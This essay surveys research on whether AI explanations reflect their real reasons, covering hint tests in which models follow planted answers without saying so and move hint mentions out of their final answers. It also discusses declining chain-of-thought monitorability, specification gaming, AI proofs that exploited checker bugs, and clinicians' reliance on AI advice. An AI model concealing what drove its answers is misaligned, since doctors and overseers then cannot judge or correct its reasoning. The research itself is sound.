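Researchers usually can't observe the real reason for a model's answer, so they supply one and check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, one medical exam question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large pockets full of microbes. The findings point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, which is option A. Suppose a researcher adds a hint that the correct answer is option B, a different immune disorder, and the model switches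 from A to B. The hint almost certainly caused the switch, so an explanation that mentions only the boy's symptoms omits the real reason.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with 100 such questions on three commercial models from 2025. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned it in about half of the cases, but followed it about as often as the other two. This is a harsh test of accuracy, because a model that has learned to cooperate with users may reasonably take their word for the answer, but its explanation should still mention the hint.

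Correct hints raised accuracy to 99 or 100%. This matters in a clinic, where a model may repeat a correct diagnosis already named in a referral letter and support it with the patient's symptoms, so that its answer looks like an independent second opinion. An experiment by Cornish and Rogers suggests that explanations are especially likely to omit this kind of help. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

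Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that experiment and reports a much larger one, on 12 models that anyone can download and 498 multiple-choice questions. It had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Have another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

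The faithfulness rate is

(kept cases that acknowledge the hint) / (all kept cases).

The overall rate was 69.7% across 10,276 cases, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this range. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size but scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The table compares the judge's results with those of a second classifier, which first searched for telltale words and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

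| What the hint claimed | Cases | Judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

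The gap in the second row probably arises because reasoning can mention a hint without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. Nearly all of the reasoning mentioned the professor, but it often seems to have then justified the answer on other grounds. A doctor who read such reasoning would see the professor's name and still misunderstand what decided the answer.

The rate in the first row may be too low, because some answers change by chance. Another of Young's hints only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also random, those cases had no influence to acknowledge, and the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

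Rates also vary between studies of the same model. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced these six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer in that study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the higher rate to blunter hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model's reasoning is in general.

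The method goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a prompt feature such as a suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also made up justifications after the fact when asked ordinary questions without planted hints, at rates that differed widely between models.

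### What reaches the final answer

A doctor often reads only the answer and the short explanation that comes with it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted answer, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, the words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 0.5% only in the answer. Both texts contained them in 32.4% of cases and neither did in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained hint words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did.

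The word lists make some of these numbers unreliable. For example, "consistent" counted as a reference to the hint about an earlier conversation, but it is also common in scientific reasoning ("consistent with an infection"). Long reasoning is more likely than a short answer to contain such words by chance, so the true gap may be smaller. The result for the stolen answer key is more convincing, because words such as "unauthorized" and "leaked" rarely appear by chance in a science question. For that hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

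Young suggests that training causes the gap. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, mentioning the leaked key in that answer might lower the reward, while mentioning it in the reasoning would not lower it and may help. The study did not test this hypothesis by varying the training.

Access to the full reasoning would therefore help an expert more than a longer answer would, but it would not fully solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning has become a less complete record of how the newest frontier models reach their answers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue as models become more capable.

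### Editing the reasoning

The hint test can show that an explanation leaves something out. To test whether the answer depends on what the explanation does contain, researchers change the text and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a model is calculating a drug dose for a child who weighs 20 kg, at 15 mg per kg, and writes "300 mg" in its reasoning. A researcher changes this to "400 mg" and lets the model continue. If the final answer is 400 mg, it depends on the written step. If it is still 300 mg, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have calculated the dose without using the text, or it may have used the text and corrected the error.

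In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. Two studies from 2026 that Young cites suggest that the end of a long chain of reasoning often has little effect on the answer. Ye and colleagues found that text beyond the first 70 to 85% had a diminishing effect. Boppana and colleagues used probes to read answers from models' internal activity, and concluded that models often settle on an answer early and then go on producing reasoning. However, being able to read an answer early with a probe doesn't prove that the model has stopped revising it.

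Afolabi and colleagues used a variant that works on commercial models, whose reasoning outsiders can't edit. They had each model list up to five steps, each with an exact quotation from the exam question. They hid one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The test deletes evidence from the question and leaves the model to reason afresh, although *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes it as deleting steps of reasoning.

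The 10% figure is weaker evidence that the explanations are unfaithful than it may seem. The boy in the exam question has silver hair, pale skin, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who honestly cited all four findings would probably make the same diagnosis if any one of them were hidden, because the other three are enough. Hiding findings in pairs would be more informative, but Afolabi and colleagues have not yet done this.

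They also argue that removing evidence helped more often than it harmed, which would be odd if the models had relied on it. But the rates of help and harm come from groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 initially got 92 of the 100 questions right, so removing passages could correct at most eight answers but could spoil up to 92. Overall, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points when passages were removed, as one would expect if the evidence mattered a little.

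### Familiar words for an unfamiliar reason

Experts are likely to find a surprising answer less surprising when it comes with reasons they already accept. Suppose an ophthalmologist asks a language model why a network classified a retinal photograph as a man's. The model might reply that the optic disc is rather round, the area around it slightly dark and the vessels highly branched. All three may be true of the eye, which makes the explanation plausible. But named features like these predict sex much less accurately than the network does, so the network must have used something else as well. The ophthalmologist could wrongly conclude that the language model has explained the result.

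Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, describes the risk using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Developers train language models to produce text that people find compelling, so the models may get better at lovely explanations without getting equally good at likely ones.

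Chacón Sartori tested language models on two tasks, choosing settings for a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) and for the training of a machine-learning model. In both, measurements could show whether a choice had worked and whether the stated reason for it was right. In the task where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations. In the other task, the explanations did better by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from the writing whether the explanation or the choice was wrong. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks are too few to show that the difference came from how much the models could observe. The result is still a reason to be careful with biological data, where much of what determines an outcome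 is not measured.

Further questions can expose some bad explanations. Kim and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a model to keep a misleading account consistent through a long, probing conversation. But a consistent explanation can still name the wrong cause, so questioning is better at exposing deception than honest error.

### Checking the argument instead

The best case for written explanations holds even if they are unfaithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning didn't cause it. A doctor treating a patient can therefore judge whether an argument is good and ignore where it came from.

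For the boy with silver hair, she can confirm the findings in his record, look up whether Chediak–Higashi syndrome causes them, and consider whether another disorder would fit as well. If the argument survives, the diagnosis is well supported, whatever process produced it. The same checks would expose the wrong answer in the hint if option B were leukocyte adhesion deficiency, since that disorder does not explain silver hair. She would not need to know that anyone had planted a hint. (A formal proof is the extreme case, because a program can check every step.)

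These checks require knowledge of the field. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians found clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all the models about equally well. This suggests that physicians can judge arguments that patients have to take on trust. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the raters saw only the text.

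Some explanations appeal to things that even an expert cannot check. The table compares an argument based on findings and published sources with a claim that an image contains a pattern typical of a disease, when no doctor can see the pattern.

| What the doctor wants to know | Argument with findings and sources | Unseen pattern in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence really there? | She compares each finding with the record | She can't tell |
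| Does it point to this disease? | She reads the cited study and checks that its patients resemble hers | She can only ask how often the model was right on earlier images |
| Could something else explain it? | She considers other diagnoses that fit the findings | She has no findings to compare |
| What would show a mistake? | A false finding, a misquoted study or a step that doesn't follow | Further tests, or the patient's later course |

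The image model may still be the more accurate of the two. But the evidence for its accuracy comes from test results on many patients, and a paragraph about the pattern adds nothing to that evidence.

Checking a written argument has limits too. A case for chemotherapy may contain only true sentences and still leave out a trial that found no benefit for small tumours. The oncologist has to look for what is missing, for example by asking the model for the strongest case against treatment and checking that too. A sound argument also supports only the answer it comes with. If the model copied the recommendation from a colleague's note, it may copy a wrong one for the next patient, so a hospital that relies on the model repeatedly still needs to know about the copying. The oncologist can test for it by deleting the note and asking again.

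Many medical reports will combine evidence that experts can check with evidence that they can't. A model might write that a slide shows subtle irregularities in the nuclei, then cite a guideline that recommends treatment for tumours with that feature. The oncologist can look up the guideline and confirm that the model quoted it correctly. But if neither she nor a pathologist can see the irregularities, the recommendation still depends on a feature they can't confirm, and the accurate citation makes it look better supported than it is.

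## Testing a conclusion that nobody can explain

The oncologist and a pathologist can still test whether a model is right when neither of them can see the irregularities it reports. Each test in the table catches only some errors.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a new hospital | Whether the model works with other patients, staff and machines | Why it fails, or whether both hospitals share a shortcut |
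| Negative control (an input without the real signal) | Whether the model "finds" a signal that isn't there | Whether it is right when the signal is present |
| Removing a suspected cue | Whether the model relied on that cue | Whether it relies on cues that nobody suspects |
| Running the model on altered inputs | How its output responds to a change | How a patient would respond to the same change |
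| Prospective trial | Whether patients do better when doctors use the model | Why they do better, or whether other kinds of patient would |
| Laboratory experiment | Whether a gene, drug or device has the predicted effect there | Whether it has the same effect outside the laboratory |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether a statement follows from the axioms | Why it is true, or whether it is the statement people had in mind |

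### Chance findings among 20,000 genes

Suppose a laboratory tests 20,000 genes for a link to relapse, and none of them has one. At the 5% significance level, each gene has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 1,000 will pass. Because gene expression levels rise and fall together, one study might produce a few hundred false hits and another several thousand.

The list is only slightly better if some genes do matter. With 100 relevant genes and an 80% chance of detecting each, the laboratory gets 80 real hits and 995 false ones (5% of the other 19,900). A gene on the list has about a 7% chance of being relevant.

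The strictest remedy, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, lowers it to 0.0000025 here. This keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5% but misses many weak effects. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule in 1995. The laboratory sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m,

and keeps the first k genes. Here p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, m is the number of tests and q is the average share of false hits that the laboratory will accept. With m = 20,000 and q = 10%, the top 50 genes qualify if the 50th p-value is at most 0.00025. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones.

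Another remedy is to test the hits again in new patients. About 64 of the 80 real hits and 50 of the 995 false ones would pass a second time, so 56% of the remaining genes would be relevant. After a third round the figure would be about 95%, but the laboratory would have lost nearly half of the 100 relevant genes.

Testing a result on new patients protects against chance findings, but not against a flaw that is repeated in every group. If a hospital always stores tumours from its sickest patients for longer, genes that react to storage will appear to be linked to severe illness in each new group of its patients.

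### What a positive result is worth

A test for a disease can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1% of people have the disease, and the test flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 people who take this test and then a second, independent test with the same accuracy.

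| Group | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Positive on the first test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Positive on both tests | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Healthy people are so common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the ill. The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after one positive result and reach 324 to 99 after two.

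The second step is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose half of the false positives come from old scars that produce a positive result on both tests. Then about 260 healthy people test positive twice, instead of 25, and only 24% of all those who test positive twice are ill. A second model trained on the same scans is therefore a poor second test, because it probably makes many of the same errors. A biopsy is much better because it examines the tissue itself.

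The same arithmetic applies to surprising claims. If only one in a hundred of a model's counterintuitive outputs is true, most of those that pass an ordinary test will still be false. But an expert has to estimate that initial proportion, and her sense of what is implausible is less reliable for conclusions drawn from thousands of variables.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work at hospitals outside their training data. They used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

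Much of the higher figure could have come from telling the two training hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of about 0.86. Networks could easily learn to do this, since one trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images. One clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

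Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each hospital. When it was much more common in images from one hospital than the other, the networks did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana, as one would expect if they were using the hospital as a shortcut.

The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because fewer than 50 of the images there showed pneumonia. Performance at outside hospitals was significantly worse in only three of the study's five comparisons, so testing at a new site can fail to reveal a shortcut. A drop at a new site can also have other causes, such as sicker patients or radiologists who define pneumonia differently.

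Researchers can use a negative control to check for a shortcut without data from another hospital. In 2020, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The networks could still separate COVID-19 images from the rest, because the two groups came from different collections. A high test score on the complete images was therefore little evidence that a network had learned to detect the disease.

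Covering the metal marker would test one suspected cue. If the prediction changed, the network must have been using the marker or reacting to the cover. Researchers can check for a reaction to the cover by covering an equally large patch elsewhere. If the prediction stayed the same, the shortcut could still be there, because many other parts of the image also differed between the hospitals. Zech and colleagues instead changed how common the disease was at each hospital, which doesn't require anyone to list all the cues first.

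### Trials and laboratory experiments

All of these tests can use existing records. In a prospective trial, researchers fix the model and the measure of success in advance, then follow new patients. In the simplest version, the hospital records the relapse scores without showing them to anyone and later compares them with actual relapses. This tests the predictions but not the effect of acting on them. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have passed this kind of trial, although sending those patients home would have been dangerous.

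A randomised trial tests the effect of acting on the scores by giving them to the doctors of some patients and not others. If 30% of patients relapse under usual care and using the score would reduce this to 20%, the trial needs about 290 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If using the score would only reduce relapses to 27%, it needs about 3,500 in each group. Either way, the result arrives five years after the last patient joins, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

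A successful trial can also fail to show why a treatment worked. RECOVERY, a British trial, later tested baricitinib, the arthritis drug that BenevolentAI had used its graph to identify as a possible COVID-19 treatment, in a comparison of about 8,100 patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those given the drug had died, compared with 14% of those given usual care alone. The graph had linked the drug both to the virus's entry into cells and to immune signalling, and these death rates don't show which of the two mattered.

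Laboratory experiments are often faster, and they can test the bottom of a ranked list as well as the top. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a network on about 2,300 compounds to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to rank about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. In the laboratory, 51 of 99 high-ranked compounds stopped growth, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked. One of the 51 was halicin, a former diabetes candidate structurally unlike most antibiotics. It also cleared infections in mice, though neither result shows that it is safe and effective in people.

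### Detectors designed by a search program

A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the two halves along perpendicular arms several kilometres long and recombines them. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes the light that comes out. Designers have to arrange the mirrors, lasers and other parts so that noise does not hide this change.

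In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described a program called Urania that searches for such designs. It starts with a large network of possible parts and adjusts their properties to reduce the simulated noise. In simulation, some of its designs did better than a planned upgrade of LIGO and could, for some signals, observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times as large. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a 50-fold increase means detecting the same event about 3.7 times as far away.

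The team published 50 of the best designs. Many of them, though not all, fit the description in Spektrum, a German science magazine, of a better detector whose workings nobody understands. The physicists traced one design's improvement to an extra ring, kilometres long, in which light circulates before it reaches the sensor. The ring reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in a detector. For the unexplained designs, a physicist can read the full parts list and calculate the noise but cannot say what principle makes it so low.

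The simulations confirm only that the designs perform well under the equations and limits in the program, and an optimiser will exploit anything the program leaves out. Dharna and colleagues collected many cases in which an AI system did what a task literally specified but not what it was meant to achieve. A detector that appears quiet only because the simulator omits a source of noise would be another such case. Physicists can guard against this by running a design through a second, independently written simulator and checking that it still works when every mirror is slightly out of place.

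Nobody has yet done the decisive test, which is to build one of these detectors at full scale. Some optimism is reasonable, because Dharna and colleagues also report that experimenters have confirmed AI-proposed experiments that researchers had at first dismissed as impossible. But those confirmations do not cover the detectors, which are far larger and more expensive. Building only the ring on a laboratory bench would be a cheaper first step, and would test the part that physicists think they understand.

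### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet understands

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that

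|π(x) − Li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes. The estimate is off by about 38,000, well within the limit of 1.1 million.

Counting more primes could never have proved the hypothesis. For example, Li(x) slightly overestimates the number of primes up to x at every large x that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates the number for infinitely many x. The first of these probably has more than 300 digits.

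On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the people who maintain Lean and its library certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it there.
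2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
4. Each logical step is valid. Several programs, written in different languages, checked an exported copy of the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these steps match four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted eight days before the release. People had therefore agreed on what would count as verification before they knew there would be a proof.

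The release also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

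Mathematicians cannot learn from any of this how the argument works. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper with the code. A written version would have run to about 60,000 pages (Alpöge's initial figure of 250,000 was a joke). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

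In early December, readers had guides to the proof but no complete account they could follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The hard part is proving a one-sided estimate for sums over primes; the Riemann hypothesis then follows by fairly standard analysis. In his own guide, a 265-page working draft written with the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein tries to explain that estimate in the style of classical number theory. So far the draft reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright, which leaves gaps in the explanation but not in the Lean proof.

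Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on 1 December. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### Repetition in AI-written proofs

AI-written proofs are hard to learn from, perhaps partly because they repeat themselves. If a proof needs the same ten-line argument in five places, writing it out each time takes 50 lines. Proving it once and citing it in one line at each place takes 15, which is 35 fewer. A reader of the shorter version also learns that the five places have something in common.

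*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of this saving proofs achieve, comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, which people have built and edited for years. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the available saving and Mathlib's achieved 73%. In the example, those rates correspond to about 39 lines and 24 lines, respectively.

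Some of the gap comes from automated commands, which fill in routine steps and can produce repetitive output. But among proofs that used no automation, the figures were still 55% and 86%. Many of OpenAI's proofs also contained unnecessary intermediate claims. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of proofs in Mathlib.

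Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors write results for other people to reuse, so a first proof by a human researcher might also compare badly with it. The measurements date from October, before the Riemann proof, and count repeated logical structure, so they can't be compared directly with the cut from 17 million lines to 76,000. That cut shows that a first AI proof can contain a great deal that the theorem doesn't need, but people may still be unable to follow the 76,000 lines that remain.

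### Whether verification is enough

Someone who only wants to use a theorem often doesn't need to understand its proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and these now hold without the "if". Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is a similar example. A later version runs a quick check on n with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which means at most about 106,000 checks for a 100-digit number. A number that passed them all was certain to be prime only if the generalised hypothesis held. Now it is certain to be prime, and a programmer can rely on that without having read the proof.

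DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, reject this view. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a proof by reading, criticising and reusing it, and they consider a verified but unreadable proof a dead end. They also object that someone has to check the checker. In the summer of 2026, Lean accepted invalid AI-written proofs that exploited bugs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too.

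This is a good argument against trusting a single program. It applies much less to the Riemann proof, which passed several checkers, two of them with formal guarantees of their own. Human referees also make mistakes, and nobody could check 17 million lines by hand.

Their objection about wrongly posed questions is stronger. Euler's formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. This is true of a cube, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. If an AI system writes its own formal definitions, it can prove a theorem about the wrong objects, and a proof checker will accept it. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already written an agreed statement in Lean. Many less famous problems have no such statement, so a person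 who understands the subject still has to read the definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

Understanding a result also helps people extend it. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) imagines that a machine had produced an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the links between equations and modular forms that made the real proof so useful elsewhere. Likewise, the certificate for the Riemann proof does not show whether the method extends to other functions. Someone who knew why each step worked could see which steps would fail for a new function and try to repair them.

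De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that part of a proof's purpose is to be intelligible. A proof that a mathematician can follow gives her a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. This is compatible with Duede's earlier view that an opaque model can yield knowledge if people can verify its output, because mathematicians can know from the checks that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still lack much of what they want from a proof. But "empty" is too strong for a result that settles hundreds of others.

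Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes five stages in the life of a proof: producing it, verifying it, explaining it, absorbing it into other work and giving it a settled place in textbooks. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so unexplained proofs will pile up. Tao warns that polished AI writing may not solve this, because it can make hard and routine steps look equally easy. When a human author takes extra care over a lemma, readers can see where to slow down.

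Researchers can also test the central idea of a proof without following every line. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, did this for a long human-written proof about a disordered chain of quantum particles. The proof shows that heat flows unusually slowly because certain rare stretches of the chain block it, and it relies on a conservative lower limit on how common those stretches are. Scardicchio and Sondhi simulated the proof's construction on chains of up to 32 particles. In the cases they could compare, the blocking stretches were at least a million times more common than that limit. Simulating short chains can't prove a theorem about arbitrarily long ones, but it provides separate evidence for the mechanism. Scardicchio and Sondhi suggest similar checks for AI-written proofs.

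Relying on verification alone is harder to justify in medicine than in mathematics. A proved theorem stays true, but a relapse model that passed a large trial can start to fail when a laboratory changes its equipment. Someone who knew which measurements the model's score depended on could test the new equipment before using it on patients, instead of waiting years for the problem to show up in their outcomes.

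## What experts do with AI advice

Even a thoroughly tested relapse model helps patients only if oncologists follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Oncologists have usually formed an opinion before they see the model's score, and for some patients the two will differ. Many experiments have measured what experts do in this situation. Most studied doctors reading medical images, where researchers can often establish the correct answer.

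### Switching and resisting

Two rates describe how experts handle disagreement with an AI. The switch rate is how often experts change to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right, and a low rate means underreliance. The resistance rate is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong, and a low rate means overreliance. To measure either rate, researchers have to know what the expert would have answered without the advice, and many experiments don't record this.

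Suppose an oncologist predicts correctly for 80% of patients whether the cancer will return, an AI does so for 90%, and their errors are independent. Their answers then combine as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist right | 72% | 8% |
| Oncologist wrong | 18% | 2% |

If she keeps every answer that the AI shares, her final accuracy is

72% + 18% × (switch rate) + 8% × (resistance rate).

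Resolving disagreements can't correct the remaining 2%, because she and the AI agree on the wrong answer. The next table compares several ways of handling the disagreements. One row uses rates measured among 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025).

| What the oncologist does | Switch rate | Resistance rate | Final accuracy |
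|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Behaves like the dermatologists | 10% | 86% | 81% |
| Always picks whoever is right | 100% | 100% | 98% |

An expert who switched to the AI's answer at the same rates as the dermatologists would gain less than one percentage point in accuracy from an AI that makes half as many errors as she does. She would gain more by tossing a coin to choose between her answer and the AI's. To be more accurate than the AI alone, she would have to switch in more than 56% of the cases where she was wrong and the AI was right, even if she resisted every piece of wrong advice.

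The 98% depends on the oncologist's and the AI's errors being independent. If some patients are hard for both, so that both are wrong on 6% of patients instead of 2%, perfect selection gives only 94%. The accuracy lost to underreliance also grows as AI improves. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the oncologist would still be right only 82% of the time at the dermatologists' rates.

### Dermatologists who seldom changed their minds

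In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists each rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating, without an explanation, and could move the slider. The researchers had told them beforehand that the AI was about 80% accurate. For five of the 24 images, the researchers had made the AI's rating wrong.

The dermatologists were right in 64% of their first judgements and 65% of their final ones. They would have reached 79% by following the AI every time, and 90% by picking the right side in every disagreement. They switched to the AI's answer in 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases where it was right and they were wrong. They kept their own answer in 487 (86%) of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

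The experts' high resistance rate seems to be mostly because they resisted advice in general, rather than because they were good at spotting the AI's errors. They abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they could have, and a wrong answer to follow right advice in only 10%.

The scoring makes switching look somewhat rarer than it was. Any slider position from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 58 on a malignant lesion responded to correct advice but didn't count as a switcher. But large moves were uncommon. On average, the dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way to the AI's rating, and only slightly further when the AI was right. The resistance rate may also be higher than it would be in practice, because the researchers assigned the AI's errors to images at random. A real model is more likely to fail on unusual or unclear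 images, where a dermatologist may also be unsure.

Experience didn't change the overall result much. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more experience. But more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

### Trust on a questionnaire

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I believe in the system". Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 57 measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. These answers only weakly predict what people do with a given piece of advice.

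Trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's ratings. Those who trusted the AI more had higher switch rates but lower resistance rates. Raising doctors' trust in AI would therefore probably reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, and it might not make anyone better at telling right advice from wrong.

People can also follow advice that they rate as poor. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays with written advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI advice, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate under either label.

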